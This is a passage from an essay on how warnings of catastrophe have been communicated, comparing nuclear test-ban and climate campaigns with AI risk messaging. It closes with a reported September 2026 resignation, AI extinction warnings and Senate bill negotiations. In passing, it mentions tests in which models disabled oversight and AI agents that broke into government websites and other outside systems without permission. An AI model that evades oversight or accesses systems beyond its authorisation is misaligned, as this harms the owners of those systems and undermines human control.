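Campaigners also used the language of doom. In 1956 the Democratic presidential candidate, Adlai Stevenson, called strontium-90 "the most dreadful poison in the world", and *Newsweek* suggested that the tests might already have doomed countless children to incurable cancer. People still made the useful distinctions, mainly because anybody could have a glass of milk tested.

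President John F. Kennedy's *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) used the language of both fear and promise. He spoke of the world's "slide toward final annihilation" and said that a full nuclear exchange could kill more than 300 million people in under an hour. He also said the treaty was "not the millennium". It would not reduce stockpiles, stop the production of weapons or restrict their use in war, and it still allowed underground tests. But he said it might ease tension, cut fallout, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and limit the arms race.

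Few of the AI texts describe the limits of their own remedies as frankly as Kennedy did. But he also dismissed the question of likelihood, as critics accuse doom-sayers of doing. He conceded that the number of sick children might look "statistically small to some" but answered that this was "not a statistical issue".

It is harder to say which fear produced the treaty. Its terms are consistent with fear of fallout, since it banned the tests that contaminated food and permitted underground tests, which mostly didn't. But Kennedy attributed the same terms to verification, because other countries could detect tests in the air from a distance, whereas checking for underground tests required inspectors, whom the Soviet government refused to admit. Fear of war may also have played a part, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had taken place only nine months before. Higuchi finds that the moral objection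 to fallout influenced some leaders and their advisers even while they treated testing as a matter of national security. He credits the treaty to that objection and to new techniques for testing underground, which let governments satisfy the public and keep developing weapons.

### The Freeze and the missile treaty

The freeze campaign of the early 1980s grew out of a general fear of annihilation. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York, and Overpeck reports polls in which as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. Proposals for a worldwide halt to AI may now be in a similar position, with most people in favour but few confident that everyone would comply. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the government never adopted the policy.

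In December 1987, however, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed".

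Overpeck is more doubtful. He finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and notes that Reagan kept insisting that new American missiles be placed in Europe to push the Soviets into negotiating. The two sides did not resume arms talks for more than a year.

The dates also weaken any simple link between the film and the treaty. Reagan had proposed scrapping this whole class of missiles in November 1981, two years before the film, and the Soviets agreed only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. The film might have made Reagan more eager for a deal, and the marches might have made a deal more popular, but the change of leader in Moscow is at least as good an explanation. The order of events is clearer for the test ban, which followed years of local campaigns and measurements of fallout, the problem the treaty addressed.

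### Fear that built weapons

The main reason to distrust messages of doom is one Kennedy gave, that each increase in tension had produced more arms and each increase in arms had produced more tension. Reagan's reaction to *The Day After* fits this pattern. According to Overpeck, the film persuaded him that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he then ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. He saw it as the best hope of preventing nuclear war, while its opponents considered it another round of the arms race.

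Fiske's psychological explanation is that thinking more about an issue strengthens people's existing views, whichever way they lean. The survivalists she describes, who built shelters and stored food, thought nuclear war was likely, survivable and impossible to prevent, so more fear would give them a reason to prepare for it.

Governments also used the language of emergency to set aside harm that was already happening. Higuchi finds that in the first years of testing, America, Britain and the Soviet Union all treated the development of nuclear weapons as so urgent that they defined the danger of fallout as little more than acute illness near the test sites. They also secretly tracked its spread around the world for military intelligence. This is an example, among officials, of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with the public couldn't have detected it,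 because their participants had no weapons programme to protect. A government that fears losing a race to superintelligence might ignore present harms in the same way.

Fear of the bomb may have harmed nuclear power as well. In *Death Rays*, a set of slides for a National Academy of Sciences panel, Weart attributes about 30,000 premature deaths from air pollution to Japan's and Germany's decisions to close reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and burn coal and gas instead. If that is right, a frightening image of nuclear power led to deaths by hiding the risks of fossil fuels. But old imagery can't be the only cause, because Fukushima was a real accident and Germany had first passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002.

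### Everyone had seen the bomb work

The largest difference between the bomb and superintelligence is that the bomb already existed when people debated its dangers. It had destroyed two cities, and by 1963 the nuclear powers had tested hundreds of devices and could measure their force. When Kennedy spoke of 300 million dead, people could dispute whether the war would happen, but hardly anyone doubted that the weapons could kill that many. Experts disagree about both whether superintelligence could cause a catastrophe and whether it would. The tests in which models disabled oversight are evidence about some of the abilities involved, but they don't demonstrate the danger as Hiroshima did.

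Today's warnings about AI are closer to Soddy's warnings about atomic energy in 1908, when he knew that the energy was there but not how anyone could release it. *The Day After* could leave out the physics because viewers already knew what the bomb did. Someone writing about AI has to explain the mechanism because readers don't already know it. Comparing AI with nuclear war gives them a picture of destruction without explaining how AI would cause it.

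The test ban also had advantages that an agreement on AI would lack. Atmospheric tests leave traces that other countries can detect from far away, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell what a company is training in one. Only four governments had the bomb in 1963, and their tests were not commercial, whereas AI companies sell useful products to the public and would lose money from a halt.

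Campaigners who want to start with harms people already recognise, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, can still take encouragement from the baby teeth. Parents who had never studied nuclear strategy helped to win a treaty because they could see what the tests were doing to their children. But Higuchi cautions that after 1963 testing moved underground, where the public paid less attention to it, and the arms race went on. A law that stopped chatbots from harming teenagers might similarly satisfy the public while companies carried on with riskier work that nobody outside could see.

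## Climate change: catastrophe messages and deadlines

Climate change is a closer match for AI than the nuclear bomb is, because its worst damage lies in the future and scientists have to estimate it. People had seen what the bomb could do before anyone negotiated a treaty about it. Campaigners have warned about climate change for more than three decades, and psychologists have tested their warnings on far more people than have taken part in any experiment on AI.

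### Gloomy messages and what people do next

In *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole studied how people respond to images and icons of climate change. They found that alarming ones attracted attention but tended to leave people feeling less able to act, which is the loss of efficacy that Witte warned about.

Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg argued in 2011 that dire messages about global warming can make people doubt the science. They first asked 97 Berkeley undergraduates about their politics, their doubts about global warming and how fair they thought the world was, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The students then read a news article that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming. The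 apocalyptic ending made students who strongly believed that the world is fair more sceptical, perhaps because such people find it hard to accept that blameless children will suffer.

In a second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that described the world as either just, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", or unjust. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that scepticism was 29% higher, and willingness to act 21% lower, among those given the just-world sentences.

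People who want gentler warnings often cite these results, but they are based on 142 people. With about 22 people in each group, the second experiment could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more, about three times the average effect of fear appeals. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Willer, Feinberg and two colleagues later called the original studies underpowered and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people.

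Some evidence that fear works has also failed to replicate. One experiment found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and feel readier for activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated it with the same materials and a similar sample and found neither effect (*Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*).

The largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a comparison group that read a passage of literature. One message was in a "doom and gloom" style, and one exercise had people write a letter for a child to read in the future.

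The gloomy message raised people's willingness to share a climate fact on social media by 12.1 percentage points, by far the largest effect in the study. The fact was that cutting meat and dairy from two of three daily meals could reduce food-related emissions by 60%. Because this fact describes a specific remedy, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear stops people from thinking about remedies.

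Sharing takes one click, so the researchers also offered a more tedious task. People could search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page a person finished, up to eight trees. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of pages people finished, and the gloomy message reduced it.

The gloomy message may have made planting a few trees seem pointless. But the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the 11 interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but the gloomy message was not among them. About half of all participants finished all eight pages, which left little room for improvement.

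The gloomy message also lowered support for climate policies among people who were already doubtful or undecided. An AI campaigner should worry about this more than about the effect on tree planting, since the legislators whose votes could change are often undecided.

Making climate change feel closer in time and place raised belief in it by 2.3 points out of 100, more than any other approach, but it also reduced tree planting. The storytelling program that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested on the topic of satellites relies on the same idea. They measured people's support for protective measures, so their results can't show whether the program would lead people to put in any effort themselves.

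More recent American studies have found small effects too. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 people. Six of them shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the political parties, and none increased donations to environmental groups. Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that statements of the scientific consensus did the most to convince people that the world has warmed. Jan Voelkel told them that a short message, like a session of physical therapy, shows what would have to change but doesn't cure anyone.

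Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) had more success in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, which tested 17 ways to get 31,324 Americans to speak up, contact politicians or give money. The most reliable was telling people that they could succeed together and would feel good about taking part, which raised some kinds of advocacy by up to 10 points. This fits the finding from health research that people respond better when they believe the recommended action works.

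Across 76 earlier American experiments with about 76,000 people, the average message moved climate attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations, and it changed support for policies less than belief in the problem. A single apocalyptic article therefore seems likely to affect public opinion less than critics fear or campaigners hope. Years of repeated messages might have a larger effect, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test this.

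### "Crisis", "emergency" and the details

These experiments mostly changed what people read about as well as how it was phrased. *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of the language. Participants saw news stories in the form of tweets, with a headline, an image and an opening line. The stories used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and they covered the effects of warming, actions against it, or both.

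*What moves the climate communications needle* (Axios, 2021) reports that the choice of term for climate change had no effect on fear, hope, support for policies, intended political action or the belief that people can solve the problem together. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. Hou and colleagues likewise found that human-like wording had little effect on views of AI. But "emergency" is an everyday word, and Americans had been hearing it applied to the climate for some time, so a sentence about humanity's last threshold might have more effect.

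Longer rewrites have done little better. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis* (2025) describes two studies of a scientific report subtitled "Perilous Times on Planet Earth". Rewriting the report as journalism, with more emphasis on what people can do, brought modest gains among Democrats, but attitudes and intentions mostly did not change.

Few of these researchers checked what people had understood, although the distortion claim is about understanding. An exception is a pair of experiments on environmental headlines rewritten to stress either a crisis or an opportunity. The crisis versions increased sharing and real donations the most, but people remembered peripheral details of the stories less well. The opportunity versions improved memory for the news.

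This finding is some of the best support for the second step of the claim, because people forgot information that was on the page. It also shows why campaigners keep using alarm, which raised money in this test. The finding would matter more if the forgotten details included the odds or the date. In a typical news story about AI, those details probably are peripheral and appear well below the headline.

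### How a range became twelve years

The UN's climate panel writes its forecasts in a form designed to keep details such as likelihood, timing and conditions together. In October 2018 it published a special report on warming of 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, the more ambitious goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The panel concluded, with high confidence, that the world was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate.

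That conclusion has three parts. The panel uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%. "High confidence" describes the state of the knowledge, which the panel rates on five levels from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The condition about the current rate is a scenario, an assumption about what people will do.

The panel reports likelihood and confidence separately because they can differ. In its 2021 report, it judged that the Atlantic current that carries warm water north is very likely to weaken this century. It had low confidence in estimates of how much, and medium confidence that the current would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

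The panel keeps its scenarios separate because future warming depends partly on people's choices. The 2021 report gives a best estimate of 1.4 °C of warming by the end of the century if emissions fall very fast, and 4.4 °C if they rise to very high levels. The panel doesn't say which is more probable, so a government can see what its decisions would change without having to predict them first.

Newspapers turned the 2018 conclusion into a warning that the world had 12 years left to avoid catastrophe. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace how this happened. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Politicians and scientists later defined "dangerous" as warming above 2 °C, and then as warming above 1.5 °C. Scientists also found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide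 emissions, which let them convert a temperature limit into a limit on total emissions, called the carbon budget. They could then estimate the time left by dividing the remaining budget by yearly emissions. Counting from 2018, the likely range was 12 to 34 years.

The slogan kept only the low end of that range and dropped the likelihood and the scenario. It also led people to take the panel's forecast of when a temperature would be reached as the date of the catastrophe itself.

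The slogan was more defensible than its critics usually acknowledge, though. The same 2018 report found that holding warming to about 1.5 °C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. "We have 12 years to nearly halve emissions" would have been a fair summary of the science, and would have included a remedy.

### What happens when the date passes

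Asayama and colleagues, who include the geographer Mike Hulme, argue that climate deadlines defeat their own purpose because politicians have a reason to extend them instead of meeting them. They understand the appeal of deadlines, which are easier to grasp and feel more urgent than gigatonnes of gas.

Governments can let warming pass 1.5 °C and promise to bring it back down later, which is called overshoot. They could also support solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight while emissions continued. Asayama and colleagues compare this to a loan that can be repaid only by removing huge amounts of carbon from the air. If nobody removes the carbon, the geoengineering has to continue indefinitely.

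They also think the word "emergency" is easy to co-opt because it doesn't specify any action. Someone could use it to justify geoengineering or authoritarian rule as easily as wind farms. They trace the word to the millenarian idea of compressed time, in which people must act before it is too late. Audiences also interpret such language through their own beliefs about how the world will end. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports on research finding that the details of people's doomsday beliefs predict whether they want to prevent dangers such as climate change and AI or ignore them.

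Critics' most serious objection to climate deadlines is that missing one makes scientists look as if they raised a false alarm. Climate damage tends to be gradual and uneven, but a countdown suggests sudden disaster when time runs out. If the deadline passes and life continues much as before, people may stop listening.

In June 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy set a deadline that has since passed. Their article in *Nature*, "Three years to safeguard our climate", said that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) noted the anniversary and asked what was supposed to happen next.

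The essay's forecast about the stricter Paris goal was roughly correct. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and then rose again, and by 2026 *The hard road back from overshoot*, in *Nature Climate Change*, described a world moving beyond 1.5 °C. But the essay had little to offer readers after 2020, when every further tenth of a degree still mattered.

The prediction that governments would stretch the deadline has held up well, since overshoot is now a normal part of climate planning. There is less evidence of a collapse in trust. Two to three years after the 2020 deadline, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that belief in climate change averaged about 86 out of 100, although many of their participants were online volunteers. The better-known 2030 deadline has not yet passed.

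### Dated forecasts of AI

People who forecast AI make similar statements and face the same risk. A headline writer could cut Altman's "few thousand days" or Yudkowsky's guess of five years, possibly two or ten, to the lowest number. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, a year that is now ending. His forecast can't strictly be wrong, because "as early as" only sets a lower limit, but his point-by-point definition lets people check how close today's systems come.

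Other dates are deadlines for human action. The six-month pause that the 2023 open letter requested never happened, and the six months passed without disaster. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, then broke up the team responsible within a year. A missed deadline for action should worry people more than AI arriving later than predicted, because it means that a safeguard is missing.

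Climate deadlines have a stronger scientific basis than AI deadlines. Scientists can measure both emissions and temperature, and the link between them has a physical explanation. AI forecasters have trends in computing power and test scores, but nobody has established how much of either would produce a superintelligence. Climate clocks are also based on emissions, which governments can count. If emissions halve, the time left roughly doubles, but nobody can calculate how many years a particular AI law would add.

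Whether a forecaster cried wolf depends on what she actually said. Suppose one expert gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, and another gives it 1%. A newspaper might report that the first expert predicts superintelligence within seven years, because her forecast implies a roughly even chance by then. But if she is right, there is still a 59% chance that it won't arrive in the first five years, and if the second expert is right, the chance is 95%. A legislator who trusted them equally at the start should, after five years without superintelligence, give the first expert 38% of that trust and the second 62%. Those five years weaken the more alarming forecast but don't refute it.

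A cliff edge may be the right image for some AI dangers, even though it misleads people about the climate. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a mistake with superintelligence could never be undone, and if they are right, there would be a real point of no return. A countdown would mislead people about the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, just as it does about sea levels.

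Short AI timelines can also be used to justify policies that the people warning about them didn't intend, because a deadline creates urgency without specifying what to do. The belief that powerful AI is two years away supports a halt, but it also supports racing to build it before China does, just as the word "emergency" can support either cutting emissions or solar geoengineering.

### Bill Gates against the doomsday view

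Promises of a future remedy make delay seem less harmful. Axios' *The dangers of "overshooting" the Paris climate targets* (2024) describes an article by researchers who thought that net-zero plans relied on "science fiction levels of speculative technology". They said governments had pretended that the world could keep burning fossil fuels and still avoid dangerous warming.

It is hard to prove that such promises cause delay, since governments have many other reasons not to act. Some of the promises have also come true. In *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates points out that the International Energy Agency once expected the world to emit 50 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2040 and now expects 30 billion. He attributes the lower forecast to cheaper solar and wind power, batteries and electric cars.

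Gates published the memo on 28 October 2025, shortly before the COP30 climate summit in Brazil. He criticises what he calls a "doomsday view", which holds that climate change will soon ruin civilisation and that nothing matters more than limiting the rise in temperature. Climate change will have serious consequences, he writes, but "it will not lead to humanity's demise". He believes this view makes many people who work on climate change concentrate too heavily on short-term targets for emissions, and takes money from better ways to help the poor. His argument applies the distortion claim to climate change, including its last step, that the language makes policy worse.

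Gates mainly argues that growth, farming and health deserve more of the limited money available, alongside new clean technology. Aid budgets are shrinking, and Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25% less money over the next five years. Gates cites work at the University of Chicago showing that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half once researchers allow for the economic growth that poor countries expect.

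Gates's evidence that doomsday thinking caused bad policy is weaker. He mentions a low-income country that banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions and suffered a food crisis. He may mean Sri Lanka, whose government imposed a ban in 2021 partly to save foreign currency and promote organic farming. Gates doesn't show that any official believed civilisation was about to end.

Four climate scientists answered Bill Gates at an online event a week later, recorded in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025). Katharine Hayhoe agreed that no scientific paper she had seen predicted human extinction from climate change in the next couple of centuries. She called the doomsday view a straw man, because scientists say that suffering increases with each tenth of a degree. She also rejected the idea that climate competes with poverty and disease for attention. She said that too many people,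 including Gates, imagine climate as the last in a row of buckets, when it is really the hole in every bucket.

Daniel Swain objected to framing climate change as either the end of humanity or a manageable problem, because this leaves out the wide range of terrible outcomes in between. He admitted that some activists blame climate change for everything, but he knew of no scientists who do. Gates was therefore criticizing a view that some activists hold, but he attributed it to far too many people.

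Zeke Hausfather was more sympathetic, and in *On the Gates climate memo* (Hausfather, 2025) he agreed with much of the memo. But he argued that cutting spending on clean energy, which was about $2 trillion worldwide in the previous year and mostly in middle-income countries, would not send the savings to vaccination programmes. If he is right, Gates has to show that the two causes compete for the same money, just as critics who say that fear of extinction drains attention from present AI harms have to show that the two concerns compete for the same attention.

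In *You can't reboot the planet if you crash it*, Mann (2025) accused Gates of thinking that every problem has a technical solution. Gates expects that, with the right investments and policies, affordable clean technologies will be ready to spread within ten years, partly because AI is speeding up the work. He has invested billions in such technologies, so he has both knowledge of the field and a stake in the forecast.

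Gates's calm, detailed, 17-page argument against exaggeration lost those conditions in the retelling about as quickly as the panel's forecast had lost its qualifications in 2018. *Scientists criticize ‘straw man’ arguments in Bill Gates climate memo* (Noor, 2025) reports that President Trump hailed the memo as a retreat from climate action, and Media Matters' *Ahead of COP30, right-wing media misrepresented Bill Gates' memo* describes commentators who used it to declare climate change over. Gates had called climate change "a very important problem" that needs solving.

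Hulme, a critic of deadlines, disagreed with Hayhoe and wrote in *Three Tough Truths About Climate* that he fully agreed with Gates. Experts who accept the same temperature forecasts can still disagree about what to fund first, and more careful language won't settle that disagreement.

### Likelihood, confidence and scenario for AI

AI has nothing as well established as the climate panel, although the International AI Safety Report was written for a similar audience. The main public estimates of AI risk usually include only one of the panel's three parts.

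| Statement | Likelihood | Confidence | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel on 1.5 °C, 2018 | At least 66% | High | Warming continues at its current rate |
| "Twelve years left" | None | None | None |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | None | None |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 3% or 0.38% by 2100, depending on the group | None, though the gap shows disagreement | None |
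| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Near-certain | Not separated from likelihood | Somebody builds superintelligence |
| Harvard audience survey, 2026 | Median of 70% after the talk | Each person's own | Advanced AI "developed unimpeded" |

The Harvard survey has all three, but its "confidence" is how sure each audience member felt, while the panel rates the evidence. A person can feel very sure with very little evidence.

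The panel's form would be most useful for scenarios. If Ann and Ben, the two invented forecasters with the same p(doom), had to begin with "if somebody builds superintelligence", Ann would say 95% and Ben 20%, which would make their disagreement obvious. A body advising governments could ask experts to estimate the risk under several conditions, such as development at the present pace, compulsory testing before release, or an international halt. The differences between those estimates would show how much the experts expect each policy to change the risk.

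Only part of the method would transfer to AI. Climate scenarios share a common unit, tonnes of greenhouse gas, and scientists can check their models against past temperatures. The nearest equivalent unit for AI is computing power, but researchers can't convert it into a chance of losing control. Most statements about AI catastrophe would have to be labelled "low confidence".

The IPCC normally assigns a likelihood only when its confidence is high, so a report that followed this rule might leave out p(doom). Price would object that leaving out a catastrophe because it is poorly understood amounts to dismissing it. The IPCC faced this problem with ice sheets in 2021. It gave a likely range for sea-level rise, then added that under very high emissions a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out, and marked that statement "low confidence". A legislator can plan for the likely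 range and still ask what it would cost to prepare for two metres.

Budescu's tests of the panel's vocabulary showed that readers can misunderstand even definitions this careful, and headlines about the panel's 2018 conclusion left out all three of its labels. Most climate scientists thought the 12-year slogan was misleading but kept quiet. Asayama and colleagues wanted the panel to contradict it in public, even if that angered the activists the slogan had inspired. Any similar body for AI would have to be willing to correct people who agree that the danger is serious.

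## The extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, a warning that AI could kill everyone went from one man's social media post to negotiations in the US Senate in two days. Climate campaigners had spent decades getting their deadlines into politics. Reporters covered both the post and the negotiations closely, so the warning can be compared with how senators interpreted it.

### Three weeks in September

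On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). He also wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Serazio, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026).

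Stanciuc thought Coxon's argument was more specific than most summaries of it. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand competition, though he did not call it fake. Researchers who see the hazards keep working because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems.

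The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the post received more than 100 million views within days, though fewer people may have read it, since X can count the same person more than once. The Associated Press published *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) on 9 September, and newspapers around the world picked up the subject.

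On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from within the company. Altman said the same day that he agreed and would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though many accounts simply list Musk as a third executive calling for a slowdown.

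AI companies kept disclosing that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, and OpenAI's agents had reached American and Australian government websites. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. On 28 September it announced that safety concerns had led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the latest of its models. On 29 September President Trump, who had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax earlier in the month, signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

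### The bill that three senators were said to have joined

Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating over a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but they had not introduced one. The News International overstated their progress, writing that the post had brought three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto one piece of legislation and describing Cruz as its co-sponsor.

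On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disagreements over how far the bill should go. By 16 September, the window for Congress to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

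*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the draft, citing a Senate aide and lobbyists. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which lawyers call a duty of care, and could send government auditors to test their products. If the government wanted to block the release of a model it thought unsafe, the federal courts would be involved and the company could challenge the decision. The same part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

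Thune told Kight, for *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (2026), that the bill would let companies choose whether to have their models tested before release, while Democrats wanted testing to be compulsory. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the Commerce Department to be able to write rules, but Thune worried that this would give the executive too much power. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). He thought the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

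Anthropic became part of the dispute in October, when someone leaked the company's own AI bill. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a firm known for promoting safety that was now on the defensive. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays reporting by Punchbowl, the three senators were close to a proposal until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted AI developers to disclose risks publicly, but it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. So the company whose staff had warned most loudly of extinction was also one of the obstacles to the leading bill, though it objected to one power rather than to regulation.

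Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September, and the House left for a six-week recess without acting.

### What the post caused

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that, according to people with knowledge of the talks, Coxon's resignation largely motivated the Senate bill. If so, one apocalyptic message did more in two days than years of careful testimony. But these people were involved in the negotiations, and it may be easier to win support for a bill that responds to public panic than for one that had been shelved.

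Much of the work on the new bill predated the panic. GZERO Media's *Senators push bipartisan AI bill for increased transparency, accountability* (2023) records that Thune and Klobuchar introduced an AI bill together in November 2023. Thune referred to their earlier work when he described the new bill. It is unlikely that anybody could design a duty of care, an audit power and a role for the courts between Tuesday and Thursday, so the post probably made an existing project a top priority.

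Even that may give it too much credit, because other things were pushing in the same direction. The OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face had become public in the summer. OpenAI was emailing congressional offices on 9 September to ask for safety legislation, and Amodei telephoned Thune before he published his essay. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked their leaders for a vote on a different bill, they based their case on something that had already happened, citing the agents that had hacked into public websites, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

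A single case can refute a rule that allows no exceptions. The duty of care is a counterexample to any claim that apocalyptic warnings always leave lawmakers unable to think of a specific measure. But nobody can rerun September 2026 with a calm resignation letter, or with the same letter and no hacked websites. The nearest comparison is 2023, when far more eminent people signed the one-sentence extinction statement and Congress passed no law on the subject. In 2023, though, no AI agent had broken into a government website. The News International offers another explanation, which is that a senior colleague confirmed what Coxon said within hours. All three differences could have had the same effect, and this case can't separate them.

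The reaction against the warnings is just as hard to explain. Amodei has argued that quasi-religious language produces a backlash, and Trump's use of the word "hoax" could be an example. Thune thought the president was partly resisting "paranoia and noise around the subject". But Trump also warned in his post that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry, and promised that AI would do more for economic development than oil or the internet. If he believed that, he might have opposed the bill however soberly its supporters spoke. Thune himself said both that the threats were real and that some people were "doing a lot of fear mongering".

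### What the five distinctions looked like on arrival

The senators have not published their draft, so the comparison relies on what they and their aides told reporters. The word "catastrophic" and the two threats in the last column come from Cruz's description, which Gold reported on 10 September.

| | Coxon's post | Hubinger's reply | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely, as against how bad | "Could"; everyone dies | Above 10%; everyone dies | No odds; "catastrophic" |
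| Cause | Self-improving superintelligence, built in a race | AI that nobody yet knows how to align | Biological or nuclear threats |
| When | By the end of the decade | Within a decade | No date |
| Reversible? | No, by implication | No, by implication | Not reported |
| Action | No specific measure | None; Anthropic has no plan | Reasonable precautions, audits, power to block a release |

Coxon's post suggested nothing readers could do. According to Witte's theory, this should have led many of them to avoid the subject. The draft added an action, because senators can write laws, and some started to.

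The draft's central idea, a duty of care, depends on a probability, but Hubinger's number disappeared. Rozen could not find out what would count as "reasonable" steps. American judges often settle that question in negligence cases with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected loss it prevents. Without an agreed probability, whoever enforces the duty decides what is reasonable. An auditor who believed Hubinger could call it reasonable to stop building the system, while one who put the chance at one in a billion could consider almost no precaution reasonable.

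The best evidence here for the distortion claim is that the cause of the danger changed. Coxon warned about systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Cruz described a bill about biological and nuclear threats, which usually means people misusing AI. If Cruz heard "it could kill us all" and thought of the most familiar weapons of mass destruction, he made the mistake that critics predict.

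A more generous reading is that the senators understood the difference and chose the danger that both parties could agree on. More people also worried about misuse than about autonomous AI in that month's polls. Without the draft or a record of the talks, either reading is possible. The law would have much the same effect in both cases, because a power to block a model's release comes too late for Coxon's scenario, in which the danger arises inside the laboratory. Several of that summer's incidents happened while companies were still testing their models.

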